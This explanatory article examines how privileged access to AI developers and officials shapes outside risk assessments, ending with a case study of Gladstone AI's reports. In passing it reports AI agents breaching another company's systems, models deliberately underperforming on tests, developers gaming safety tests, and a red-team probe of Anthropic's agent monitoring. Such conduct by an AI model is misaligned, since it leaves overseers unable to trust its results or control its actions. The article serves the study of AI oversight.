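# How privileged access to AI developers and government officials shapes outside risk assessments

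## What privileged access is and why outside assessors need it

Privileged access is access to people, documents, models, internal systems or officials that the public does not have. In AI risk assessment, it mostly means access to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Governments and customers want to know whether someone could use one of these models to break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and whether a model might act against the wishes of the people running it. Outside assessors (consultancies, companies and nonprofits separate from both the developer and government) try to answer these questions, but the developer under assessment holds most of the evidence.

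In the summer of 2026, the public learned that OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI that November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Outside assessors could not confirm or refute that number by testing ChatGPT, because OpenAI keeps the records of what its agents did.

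Developers publish a good deal about their models, usually in a "system card" that accompanies a release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why this is not enough. Published material seldom includes the exact conditions of a test, and a reader cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Some models are never released outside the company that built them. Developers also hold back details that would help an attacker, such as how they think someone might misuse a model to make chemical or biological weapons. A capable enough model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which is hard to spot from its final answers.

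Anthropic accepts that the gap exists. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company compares its situation to banking, where regulators station examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its risks better than any outsider does. Anthropic also says it does not publish everything because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially secret. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders cannot tell which of them explains a particular omission, or whether the company left something out because it was embarrassing.

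### Who the assessors are

Gladstone AI is a consultancy whose main audience is the US government. It was a four-person firm about a year old when the State Department commissioned it in 2022 to study the risks of AI, according to *Avoiding extinction*, GZERO's interview with its chief executive, Jeremie Harris. Besides assessing risks, it sells reports, briefings and software, and advocates on AI policy. In one announcement, Gladstone AI (2024) advertised itself as the first company to deliver an application powered by OpenAI's GPT-4 to the US Air Force and urged Congress to explore licensing and liability rules for AI.

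Beth Barnes founded the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) in 2022 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI, partly because she thought a neutral third party should be developing tests of dangerous abilities, TIME reported in 2024. METR is mainly interested in whether models can act autonomously, and it seeks evidence from developers to judge this. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, carries out narrower reviews for Anthropic, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

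Commercial testers sell testing as a service. Irregular specialises in cybersecurity and published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. Faculty, a London company, builds AI systems for businesses and public bodies and also tests models. Vals AI, in San Francisco, scores models on professional work such as law and finance, and its scores are most useful to buyers choosing between models. The field is small, and Brundage and colleagues add that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

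### What access can cover

Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty sources of information an assessor might use, from model weights to board minutes to casual conversations with employees. Most fall into four categories: staff, documents, models and internal systems. Government officials are a fifth category, outside the developer.

Staff can tell assessors things that aren't in any document. In its work for the State Department, Gladstone AI heard from an expert with "direct knowledge" of one AI company, who judged that the company was gaming its safety tests. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) explains that a developer who knows the questions in advance can adjust the model to pass, which may only teach the model to hide the dangerous behaviour. The test results would not reveal this, and a company is unlikely to record it in a document meant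 for reviewers. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, makes a broader case for interviewing employees, saying that they "tell you what you're missing."

Documents let an assessor check the evidence behind a published claim. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. It wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on the unpublished survey questions, which asked whether the model could soon stand in for an entry-level researcher. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the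 chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. Anthropic's correspondence with METR also showed that one participant had never directly answered the question, so "none of the participants" was inaccurate. Someone who interviewed a few of the 16 could easily have missed both points.

Access to a model lets the assessor run tests that the developer did not think of or did not want to run. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, along with the raw chains of thought, the text a model generates while working toward an answer. Developers can also supply a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse requests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that such versions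 better show the upper limit of a model's abilities. When a public chatbot declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, the user cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is refusing to share it.

An assessor who can use a model only through a web interface cannot see the developer's internal systems, including its agent monitoring software, security controls, incident logs and staff messaging. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's agent monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. These could have existed even if the model had passed every test of its behaviour. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that Anthropic went further in October 2026 and gave six METR staff office space, company hardware and tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk teams. This kind of arrangement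 is an embedded assessment.

Officials usually know less than a developer about its models, but more about weapons and hostile states. An AI engineer can establish that a model answers a question about toxins correctly, but people who have studied weapons programmes are needed to judge whether that answer removes a real obstacle for someone building a weapon. Harris told GZERO that Gladstone AI held workshops at which experts on weapons of mass destruction from across the US government critiqued its analysis and recommendations. He did not say what the firm changed as a result, so the interview is evidence that the workshops took place, but not that they improved the report.

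A developer can grant some of these kinds of access and refuse others, so readers can't tell from the phrase "deep access" alone what an assessor saw. OpenAI promised "deep access" to four organisations in November 2026, and ITPro reported that they may receive source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models, among other things. But Boise State Public Radio reported that, by Von Arx's reading of the terms, only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

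### Black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

The vocabulary for access to models is more exact and partly borrowed from software testing, and it is easier to follow with a rough idea of how a language model works. Training fixes a very large set of numbers, called the weights. When a user types a question, the model converts the text into numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation, producing intermediate values called activations. It then assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, selects one, and repeats the process. An ordinary user sees only the selected text.

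The table takes its access levels from Brundage and colleagues, and its examples of how those levels are used from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). That paper coined the term "outside-the-box".

| Access level | What the assessor gets | What the assessor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and analyse outputs | Run sets of test questions; try by hand to provoke harmful answers |
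| Grey-box | A partial view of the workings, such as chains of thought, probabilities or some activations | Use the probabilities to guide attacks on the safeguards |
| White-box | All activations, the weights and the architecture | Calculate attacks directly; study the mechanisms behind a behaviour |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation, logs, helpful-only models, custom further training, company records | Trace a fault to the data or method that caused it; aim tests at likely weak points |

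Grey-box access includes everything in black-box access, and white-box access includes everything in both. Outside-the-box access is separate, so an assessor might have either the training records or the weights without the other.

The main practical advantage of white-box over black-box access is that it makes harmful inputs easier to find. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so a black-box assessor has to guess which ones might cause trouble. An assessor with the model's weights can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would alter the output, and follow them step by step towards an input that defeats the safeguards. White-box access also allows fine-tuning, a brief period of further training, which can bring out a harmful ability that the model had but did not display. Casper and colleagues add that a black-box assessor cannot separate the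 model from any filter the developer has placed around it. If the filter blocks a dangerous answer, the model appears safe, but anyone who gets past the filter can still obtain that answer.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that it carries fewer risks than stronger forms of access and yields results faithful to how the system behaves in practice. Testing the system's actual behaviour is an advantage over reading documents, but only if the system tested is the one that users get. Brundage and colleagues describe providers who substitute weaker versions when demand is high, or update a model halfway through an evaluation, without telling the evaluator.

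The boundaries between levels are not settled either. Brundage and colleagues class chains of thought as grey-box, while Charnock and colleagues allow that a black-box assessor may sometimes see them. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while the table above counts it as outside-the-box access. Two assessors who both report "black-box access" may therefore have seen quite different things, which is a good reason for auditors to disclose exactly what access and methods they used, as Casper and colleagues ask.

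Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate dimension of access. They note that Apollo Research, then a nonprofit evaluator, and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Full access to a model's weights is of little use to a team without time to design an experiment. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field and found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only black-box access, and few received it more than a few weeks before a model's release.

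### Assessment quality

Whether more access produces a better assessment depends on what "better" means, and it can mean four different things. An assessment is accurate if its conclusions match the facts. It is complete if it covers the risks that matter, including any the developer would have preferred to leave out. It is checkable if people without the same access can test its claims, and independent if nobody with a stake in the result shaped the conclusions.

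Access can make a report more accurate and complete but harder to check. For example, an expert told Gladstone AI that a company was gaming its safety tests. If the tip was true, it made the report more accurate and complete than any study of published test scores could have been. But the report identified neither the expert nor the company, so readers cannot ask how the expert knew, the company has no specific accusation to answer, and other researchers have nothing to replicate. Harris told Perrigo that many of the insiders who shared concerns expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they blew the whistle publicly, so they might well have said nothing if Gladstone AI had insisted on naming them.

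Contracts can also limit what assessors publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi, reproduces the terms for Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule keeps rumour out of Apollo's reports, but it may also keep out true statements from employees. Apollo can, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to attest.

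## How access could improve or distort an assessment, in theory

An assessor can miss a problem that exists (a false negative) or report one that doesn't (a false positive). Charnock and colleagues argued in January 2026 that more access reduces both kinds of error.

### What access adds

Many false negatives come from testing too little. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten, on average. An assessor with time for only five attempts has a 59% chance of seeing only failures (0.9⁵). With fifty attempts, the chance falls to about 0.5%. Time and generous usage limits therefore matter even to a team with only black-box access. Charnock and colleagues add that an assessor who can see the model's probabilities gets a more precise estimate from the same number of attempts. They also write that evaluators with three weeks or less can rarely rerun failed tests. Under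 the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations.

Access also gives assessors context for interpreting test results. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, because the developer's standing instructions to it (the "system prompt") forbid the task, or because the assessor's own software broke. The score is the same in all three cases, but an assessor who can read the system prompt, the chain of thought and the developer's internal results has a good chance of telling them apart. Context can also remove a false alarm, for instance if a worrying answer depended on tools that users never receive.

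An assessor with inside access can investigate an unexpected result by asking the engineer who built the system, requesting the logs and testing again, while an outsider can often only report it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that working on site makes such requests easier, especially for sensitive material, and lets assessors compare documented practices with what staff do.

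This case rests mainly on reasoning about how tests work. The January paper noted that external evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on closed models, so the evidence that these methods help came from models whose weights anyone can download. It also listed impartiality as a benefit of access, saying that external reviewers have no clear conflict of interest. In September, Charnock and a largely different group of co-authors warned that evaluators may soften their findings if they depend on a developer for future work or grow close to its staff. The September view is more convincing because evaluators who get their evidence from a developer also have a reason to be lenient towards it.

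Access can distort an assessment through selection effects, dependence on continued access, control over publication, and the assessor's adoption of a host's or client's outlook. None of these always favours the developer. Worried employees, security agencies and foundations that fund safety work also grant or pay for access, and they can push an assessment towards alarm.

### Selection effects

A selection effect arises when the people who talk to an assessor differ from those who don't. For example, a developer might have 1,000 staff, of whom 200 are seriously worried about its safety practices. If an assessor invites everyone to an interview, the worried staff have more reason to accept, so perhaps 30% of them agree and only 5% of the rest do. These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the other calculations below.

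The assessor meets 60 worried employees (30% of 200) and 40 others (5% of 800). So 60 of the 100 interviewees are worried, against 20% of the staff. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result. The vertical bar means "given that":

P(worried | talks) = P(talks | worried) × P(worried) ÷ P(talks)

= (0.30 × 0.20) ÷ (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80)

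= 0.06 ÷ 0.10 = 60%

More interviews would not remove the distortion, which comes from the ratio between the two response rates, here six to one. If both rates doubled, the assessor would speak to 200 people, and 60% of them would still be worried. An assessor who knew the ratio could correct for it by dividing the odds among interviewees (60 to 40, or 1.5) by six. The result is 0.25, or one worried employee for every four who are not. But people who decline an interview seldom explain why, so the assessor usually has to guess the ratio.

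Interviews with volunteers are a poor guide to how common an opinion is, but they still support some conclusions. If 60 interviewees from a staff of 1,000 are worried, then at least 6% of the staff are worried. Volunteers are also a good source of leads. If an engineer says that a colleague switched off a monitoring system, whether that is true doesn't depend on how many others share the engineer's concerns.

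Fear of retaliation can reverse the bias by keeping worried employees from talking. If 200 of a company's 1,000 employees are worried, and only 5% of them agree to talk while 30% of the others do, the assessor interviews 250 people, of whom only 10, or 4%, are worried. In their September paper, Charnock and colleagues raise the related possibility that employees may censor themselves around embedded evaluators or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators cannot see.

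Developers can also bias an assessment by choosing when it happens and who does it. A developer may invite reviewers when it expects a good result, and if it knows the date in advance, it can tidy up its documents. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. The assessors who remain may be the ones developers are comfortable with. Self-selection could bias assessments in the other direction, because people who make a career of assessing AI risk probably thought the risk was large before they started.

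### Access dependence

Access dependence is an assessor's need to stay on good terms with whoever grants its access. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure as implicit: developers take part voluntarily, so an assessor that wants to see the next model has a reason to avoid findings that might sour the relationship. A simple rule describes the choice. The assessor publishes an adverse finding if

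B > p × V

where B is the benefit of publishing, p is the probability that publishing costs the assessor its access, and V is the future value of that access. If V is 100 and p is 20%, the expected cost of publishing is 20. The assessor would publish a finding worth 30 and hold back one worth 10. Minor and ambiguous findings therefore suffer first, and a reader who sees an assessor publish something grave can't infer that it publishes everything.

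Even an assessor that cares only about public safety might follow this rule, staying quiet about a small flaw this year to keep the access it would need to report a catastrophic one next year. But V depends on the assessor's own future conduct. If it would also stay quiet next year, for the same reason, its continued access is worth much less to the public than it supposes. The developer may still benefit by fixing flaws it hears about in private, and the assessor keeps its fees and standing.

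Stock analysts face a similar problem because company managers can choose whom to brief. In *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias*, Lim (2001) modelled analysts who accept some bias in exchange for better access to management, and found that the forecasts with the smallest expected error are optimistic. This is possible because a forecast's average squared error equals its variance, a measure of how widely it scatters, plus the square of its bias. An analyst without access might be right on average but have a variance of 9, for an average squared error of 9. One who flatters managers might be 1 too high on average but, thanks to what the managers reveal, have a variance of only 4, which gives a lower average squared error of 4 + 1 = 5 despite the bias.

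Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management*, studied the years before Regulation Fair Disclosure, a US rule that restricted private briefings. Some analysts issued optimistic forecasts early and pessimistic ones shortly before the results, which gave managers an easy target to beat. These analysts forecast earnings more accurately than others, and their employers were less likely to fire them.

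The comparison with AI assessors is limited because few AI risk assessments are tested against the facts the way earnings forecasts are. Companies report earnings every quarter, so investors can learn an analyst's usual bias and correct for it. A reader who suspects an AI assessor of flattery has no such track record for estimating how far the assessment is skewed.

Reputation changes the calculation. A finding that the assessor suppresses may come out anyway, with probability q, and cost the assessor R in lost credibility. It should then publish if

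B + q × R > p × V

In the earlier example, the finding was worth 10, less than the expected loss of 20 from publishing it. A 30% chance of an exposure that would mean a loss of 50 adds 15 to the value of publishing, and the total of 25 exceeds 20, which favours publication. But the size of R depends on whose opinion matters to the assessor, because readers admire candour while a developer choosing its next assessor may prefer discretion.

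Rivals can make an assessor more or less candid. If another team is examining the same system, it may publish the flaw, which raises q and should make the assessor more candid. If the rival is instead waiting to take over the contract, the developer can easily switch, which raises p and should make the assessor more willing to please the developer. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

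An assessor who gets access from many organizations also loses less if one of them withdraws it. Brundage and colleagues report that in other industries, the usual warning threshold is a single client providing 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. They doubt that frontier AI auditors could easily stay below that threshold, because there are so few frontier developers.

The same rule applies to those who grant access in the hope of bad news, but with them a reassuring finding is the one that could lose the assessor access or funding. A worried insider may stop passing on documents if the assessor concludes that the worry was misplaced. A security agency may not renew its contract with a consultancy that finds few threats, and a foundation concerned with catastrophic risk may lose interest in a grantee who decides that the risk is small.

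### Control over publication

Readers learn about a flaw only if the assessor finds it and the finding is made public. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, quotes a standard definition in accounting research from a 1981 paper by DeAngelo: audit quality is the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in a client's accounting system and reports it. Deeper access raises the chance of discovery, but the contract that grants it may lower the chance of a report.

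Suppose a system has a serious flaw with probability 50% and assessors never raise false alarms. An outsider finds the flaw, if there is one, 30% of the time. An insider finds it 80% of the time. A second insider is equally skilled, but the developer blocks half of all adverse findings, and the published report then reads as though there had been nothing to find. Readers hear of 80% × 50% = 40% of flaws from this insider, and in the other 60% of cases they see a clean report. By Bayes' rule,

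P(flaw | clean report) = P(clean report | flaw) × P(flaw) ÷ P(clean report)

| Assessor | Flaw and clean report | No flaw and clean report | All clean reports | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.35 ÷ 0.85 = 41% |
| Insider, free to publish | 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 ÷ 0.60 = 17% |
| Insider, half of adverse findings blocked | 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 ÷ 0.80 = 38% |

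Blocking half the findings removes most of the reassurance that access provided. The danger is greater for readers who don't know about the blocking, because they see a clean report from an expert with deep access and put the chance of a flaw at 17%, when it is more than twice that. If the developer blocked more than 62.5% of adverse findings, readers would hear of fewer than 30% of flaws, and the insider's clean report would be less reassuring than the outsider's.

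Accepting such terms still has some advantages. Charnock and colleagues consider "exit clauses", which let a developer prevent publication of the findings, and acknowledge that these might persuade reluctant companies to take part. Even the restricted insider in the example tells readers slightly more than the outsider does. The developer also learns privately of 80% of flaws instead of 30% and may fix them, though the public loses the means to find out whether it did.

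Visible redactions would recover much of the information. If every blocked finding in the example left a marked gap, a reader who saw a gap would know that a flaw existed, and a report without a gap would again mean a 17% chance of a flaw. Real redactions also cover trade secrets and details useful to attackers, so a gap is weaker evidence of a flaw. Letting the assessor say whether a redaction affects the conclusions, as Charnock and colleagues recommend, helps.

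Brundage and colleagues would apply similar reasoning to refusals of access. In their view, an auditor should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses without adequate justification. Bayes' rule supports this inference if companies with something to hide refuse more often than other companies.

Government clients can also restrict publication. If an agency classifies the evidence but not the conclusion, the public may get a frightening conclusion without the facts needed to dispute it.

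### Adopting the outlook of hosts or clients

An assessor can also come to share the host's views without any deliberate calculation. The legal scholar James Kwak developed this idea for financial regulators in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, a 2013 book chapter. In ProMarket's summary of Kwak's three mechanisms, regulators tend to adopt the positions of people they see as part of their own group, people they think have higher status than they do, and people in their social networks. All three could affect someone who works for months among the engineers of a famous AI company, particularly if that person used to be one.

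People in this position are often unaware of the change. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls the process "moral seduction". Experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that affiliation with an interested party swayed private judgments as well as public statements. An assessor following the publish-or-keep-access rule knows what it has left out, and a whistleblower or a penalty might bring it to light. Penalties for concealment would have no effect on an assessor who sincerely shares the host's view, because that assessor is not concealing anything.

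An assessor may just as well pick up a fearful outlook. Safety researchers who think their employer is reckless are persuasive, and so are weapons officials whose job is to imagine attacks. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) warn of both industry capture and ideological capture in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They want lawmakers to set the criteria for which AI systems need independent checks, so that verifiers do not decide which risks deserve regulation.

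An assessor who becomes less worried after three months in a developer's offices may have absorbed the company's optimism, or may have watched its safeguards work. Access is meant to teach assessors things that change their minds, so a change of mind doesn't by itself show capture. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that this kind of capture is hard to prove because regulatory decisions always have more than enough other causes. A partial remedy, which Charnock and colleagues suggest for long placements, is periodic review of the findings by colleagues who don't work inside the developer.

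### Structural independence

These problems come more from the assessor's situation than from its character. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) use the term "structural independence" for an assessment process designed to leave assessors free enough of the developer to scrutinise its systems. They point out that many early audits described as external were hybrids, in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes veto negative results. Such conditions can also favour quick quantitative tests over slower investigations.

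People in financial auditing have argued for decades about whether auditors can be independent of the organizations that pay them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* sets out the objection that auditors are "hired, paid, and even fired by the organizations that they audit". The American accountants' professional body acknowledged the pressure but held that auditors could still be independent enough for readers to rely on them. Brundage and colleagues argue that a fixed fee does not remove the pressure, because an auditor may still believe that future work or access depends on a favourable result.

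Working without pay does not make an assessor fully independent of the developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) values third-party assessment because it is free of commercial and contractual ties to developers, but notes that third parties need the developers' permission and access to do the work. Kalkar and colleagues observe that the company controls the terms whether it pays the evaluator or only invites it.

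In terms of the publication rule, an assessor is structurally independent of its host if an adverse finding doesn't raise p and the host can't block the finding. Legal requirements may secure only part of this independence. From 2028, an Illinois law will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Developers will no longer be able to go without an auditor, but if they can still replace a harsh one with a gentler one, p will hardly change for an individual audit firm.

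Ziosi and colleagues collect remedies that go further. If a common fund pays assessors and a regulator assigns them in rotation, no developer can punish a critic by hiring someone else. A legal right to publish critical findings would keep developers from blocking them. Rotation has a drawback, because each new team must learn the developer's systems from the beginning, and familiarity with those systems is one of the main benefits of embedding. None of these measures changes which employees agree to talk, or removes the influence of a foundation or security agency that expects alarming results.

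### Predictions that evidence can test

If access improves accuracy, assessors with more access should find flaws that others missed in the same system and also find that some of the outsiders' concerns are unfounded. Later incidents and repairs can show which assessments were right. The number of findings alone is a weak measure of accuracy, because an assessor who sees more has more to report.

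When an assessor replaces volunteers with a random sample of staff, the share who are worried should fall if worried employees had been keener to talk, and rise if fear had kept them away. If managers are selective about access, reviews commissioned when the developer chooses should be more favourable than unannounced ones.

If assessors soften their findings to keep access, they should do so most on the subjects their host cares about most. Mest and Plummer (2003), in *Analysts' Rationality and Forecast Bias*, proposed that analysts would bias a forecast less if managers cared less about the figure, and tested this by comparing forecasts of earnings and sales. An AI assessor might similarly use gentle wording about whether a model is safe to release but criticize its documentation bluntly. This theory also predicts that assessors will soften their findings more as they rely more on a single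 host, and that developers will be less willing to readmit assessors who have embarrassed them. Harsher assessments of companies that deny an assessor access are weaker evidence of this effect, because the assessor also knows less about those companies.

Distortion through control over publication is the easiest kind to test for if both the private draft and the published report are available. If it occurred, the draft should contain more adverse findings than the report, and the cuts should remove embarrassing passages more often than the need for secrecy can explain.

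If assessors adopt the outlook of the people they work with, their judgments would probably shift over time, in private as well as in public. Working with a developer's managers would make them less worried, and working with frightened insiders or security officials would make them more worried. To check whether an assessor's view changed because of the evidence, someone could give the same evidence to colleagues who never met those people. If the colleagues reach the same conclusion, the assessor probably learned something. If they don't, the assessor has either absorbed the outlook of the people around them or knows something that was left out of the evidence the colleagues saw.

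## Reports built on insider interviews: Gladstone AI, 2022 to 2025

Gladstone AI, the consultancy that studied AI risks for the US State Department, drew much of the evidence for two reports, published in March 2024 and April 2025, from conversations. Many of the people quoted and companies discussed are anonymous, so readers have to judge the reports largely by how Gladstone found its sources and used what they said.

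### How the authors found their sources

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who run Gladstone AI, had friends at OpenAI before they founded the firm. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) write that talking to these friends in 2020 helped persuade them to work on AI and national security. They were independent researchers then, but were already hearing about developers' confidential training runs. They later used the leaks that gave them this access as evidence that a foreign intelligence service could probably follow a company's secret work, since two outsiders with the right friends could.

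For *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) searched more widely. (Mark Beall is a former Defense Department official.) Over thirteen months they consulted more than 200 people from the US, British and Canadian governments, cloud computing companies, AI safety organisations and the security field, as well as "formal and informal contacts" at the frontier developers. VentureBeat reports that these contacts included both executives and researchers. During a formal tour of one developer, a researcher took Jeremie Harris aside to tell him what the report should recommend.

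Jeremie Harris told GZERO that Gladstone's team already knew who the field's main contributors were and had spoken to many of them. They tried to reach every significant group with an informed opinion, including company leaders, sceptics about AI risk and worried researchers. Social scientists call this purposive sampling, which means choosing people for what they know rather than at random. It can bring in a range of views but can't show how common each one is. Harris gave GZERO no breakdown of the 200 interviewees, so readers of the interview can't tell whether ten or a hundred of them worked for frontier developers.

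Worried employees also had a reason to seek out Gladstone. Harris told Perrigo that the project had become a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their employers would avoid catastrophe, so worried staff probably made up a larger share of the interviewees than of the workforce.

The Harris brothers' opinions may also have affected the choice of sources. They had been briefing US officials on the risks of AI since 2021, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, so they had spent a year warning officials about the danger before they began investigating it, and they did not start as neutrals. In a thread announcing the first report, which Zvi (2024) reproduces in *On the Gladstone Report*, Edouard Harris wrote that the team began with "concerns, but no preconceptions" and looked for reasons to change its mind. The team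 may well have listened to sceptics.

### What the insiders said

Many of the complaints were about security. The 2024 report, as Perrigo quotes it, says that many technical staff privately judged their employers' defences too weak to stop a sophisticated, persistent attacker from stealing their secrets. A researcher at one developer described a running joke that the company was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because spies were probably taking everything. Others worried about safety more broadly. One said that their company was lax because it did not want to slow down. Another feared that their employer could not contain the human-level AI it expected to build soon.

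Gladstone AI also told The Washington Times (2024) that employees took their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work and that some people ran experiments on AI models without proper supervision. Edouard Harris passed on a story about a security official at one developer who was sure that China had not stolen the company's work because no Chinese model had matched it in public rankings. This is poor reasoning, since China could have stolen the work without releasing a model that showed it. But the official said it to an AI worker, an insider relayed the conversation to Gladstone AI, and Gladstone AI told the newspaper, so a qualification could easily have been lost.

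How much these statements prove depends on what the speaker could know. An employee can reliably report seeing a colleague work in a café, but judging whether a foreign state could steal a company's models takes security expertise, which an AI researcher may lack. The joke shows that staff had a low opinion of their company's security, but it isn't evidence of theft.

In December 2023, Gladstone AI also asked a handful of researchers at frontier developers how likely the world was to end up on a path to an AI catastrophe during 2024. *On the Gladstone Report* gives the range of answers as 4% to 20%. With so few respondents, a different group might have given a quite different range.

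### From interviews to a limit on computing power

The insiders' accounts supported the 2024 recommendations. Staff described managers under pressure to move fast, which suggested that companies would not restrain themselves. Their complaints about security suggested that a hostile state might obtain whatever a developer built. An expert's tip that one company was gaming its safety tests supported the report's warning that regulators should not rely heavily on such tests. Computing power is an attractive alternative for a regulator who distrusts test results, because the regulator can estimate how much a company has from the chips it owns, without asking the company how dangerous its models are.

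The report therefore recommended that Congress make it illegal to train AI models with more than a certain amount of computing power. A new federal agency would set the limit, and developers would need its permission to train and deploy models above a lower threshold. TIME lists other proposals, including tightening controls on AI chips, spending more on safety research and urgently considering whether to outlaw publishing the weights of powerful models, possibly with jail terms for violations. Harris and colleagues also wanted an international agency to monitor compliance with safeguards that countries would write into international law.

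To choose a limit, the authors used the idea of an "AI breakout timeline", the time someone would need to train a system from scratch that equals the current best. They worked through an example with a timeline of 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4. The basic arithmetic is simple. Suppose such a model takes 10²⁵ operations to train (a round number for illustration). Eighteen months is about 4.7 × 10⁷ seconds, so anyone limited to

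10²⁵ ÷ (4.7 × 10⁷) ≈ 2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

would need at least 18 months. If a better algorithm halved the number of operations, the timeline would shrink to nine months, and regulators would have to halve the permitted computing power to restore it. The report acknowledged this weakness. According to TIME, it conceded that progress in algorithms might eventually make such limits impractical, and suggested that the agency could explore blocking the publication of research on efficiency.

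Greg Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the limit without an outside shock. US policy at the time was to require more transparency above certain levels of computing power, not to ban training. He sympathised with the worry that openly published models make risks harder to manage, but asked whether a ban would send open-source developers to Europe.

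Zvi agreed with most of the report's picture of the risks but thought the computing thresholds too aggressive. Edouard Harris replied that every number in the report was only an example, meant to show how a regulator could calculate a consistent set of thresholds. Zvi accepted the correction but answered that people would treat the numbers as proposals anyway, and that Gladstone should have used the ones it would actually pick. TIME described the threshold near GPT-4 as an example, but an example that would have banned any model much larger than the best ones of the day was bound to influence how people saw the whole plan.

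Zvi also thought the report would fail to convince an informed sceptic, a criticism that bears more directly on its method. He believed the insiders' stories, but he already held similar views. A sceptic who doubted the stories had no names, documents or test results to examine. The report also relied on insiders' authority to answer the objection that AI progress might soon stall. *On the Gladstone Report* summarises the answer: the developers and their engineers are best placed to know, and they do not expect a stall. Insiders do know things that outsiders don't, but people who expect AI to stall are also less likely to take a job building it.

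TIME points out that parts of the plan called for heavy investment in teaching officials about AI, and Gladstone AI sold such briefings. Beall had left the firm to start a political action committee for AI safety, which launched on the day the report came out. These interests give readers good reason to want evidence that someone else can check, though they don't make the findings wrong.

### The 2025 report and the data centre visit

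*America's Superintelligence Project* looks at what the US government would need to do if it backed a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at everything. Harris and Harris spent twelve months on the report and interviewed more than 100 specialists. They list former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, people who had run cyber operations for governments, researchers and executives at top AI developers, constitutional lawyers, data centre builders and export control experts. They also spoke to dozens of congressional offices.

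In November 2024, Gladstone AI visited a data centre housing AI computing clusters with a team of former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. The visitors assessed its security as an attacker would and concluded that some cheap attacks could disable it for months. Gladstone could also ask the centre's head of security how long repairs would take. The published report omits the attack methods because the people involved asked Gladstone not to disclose them.

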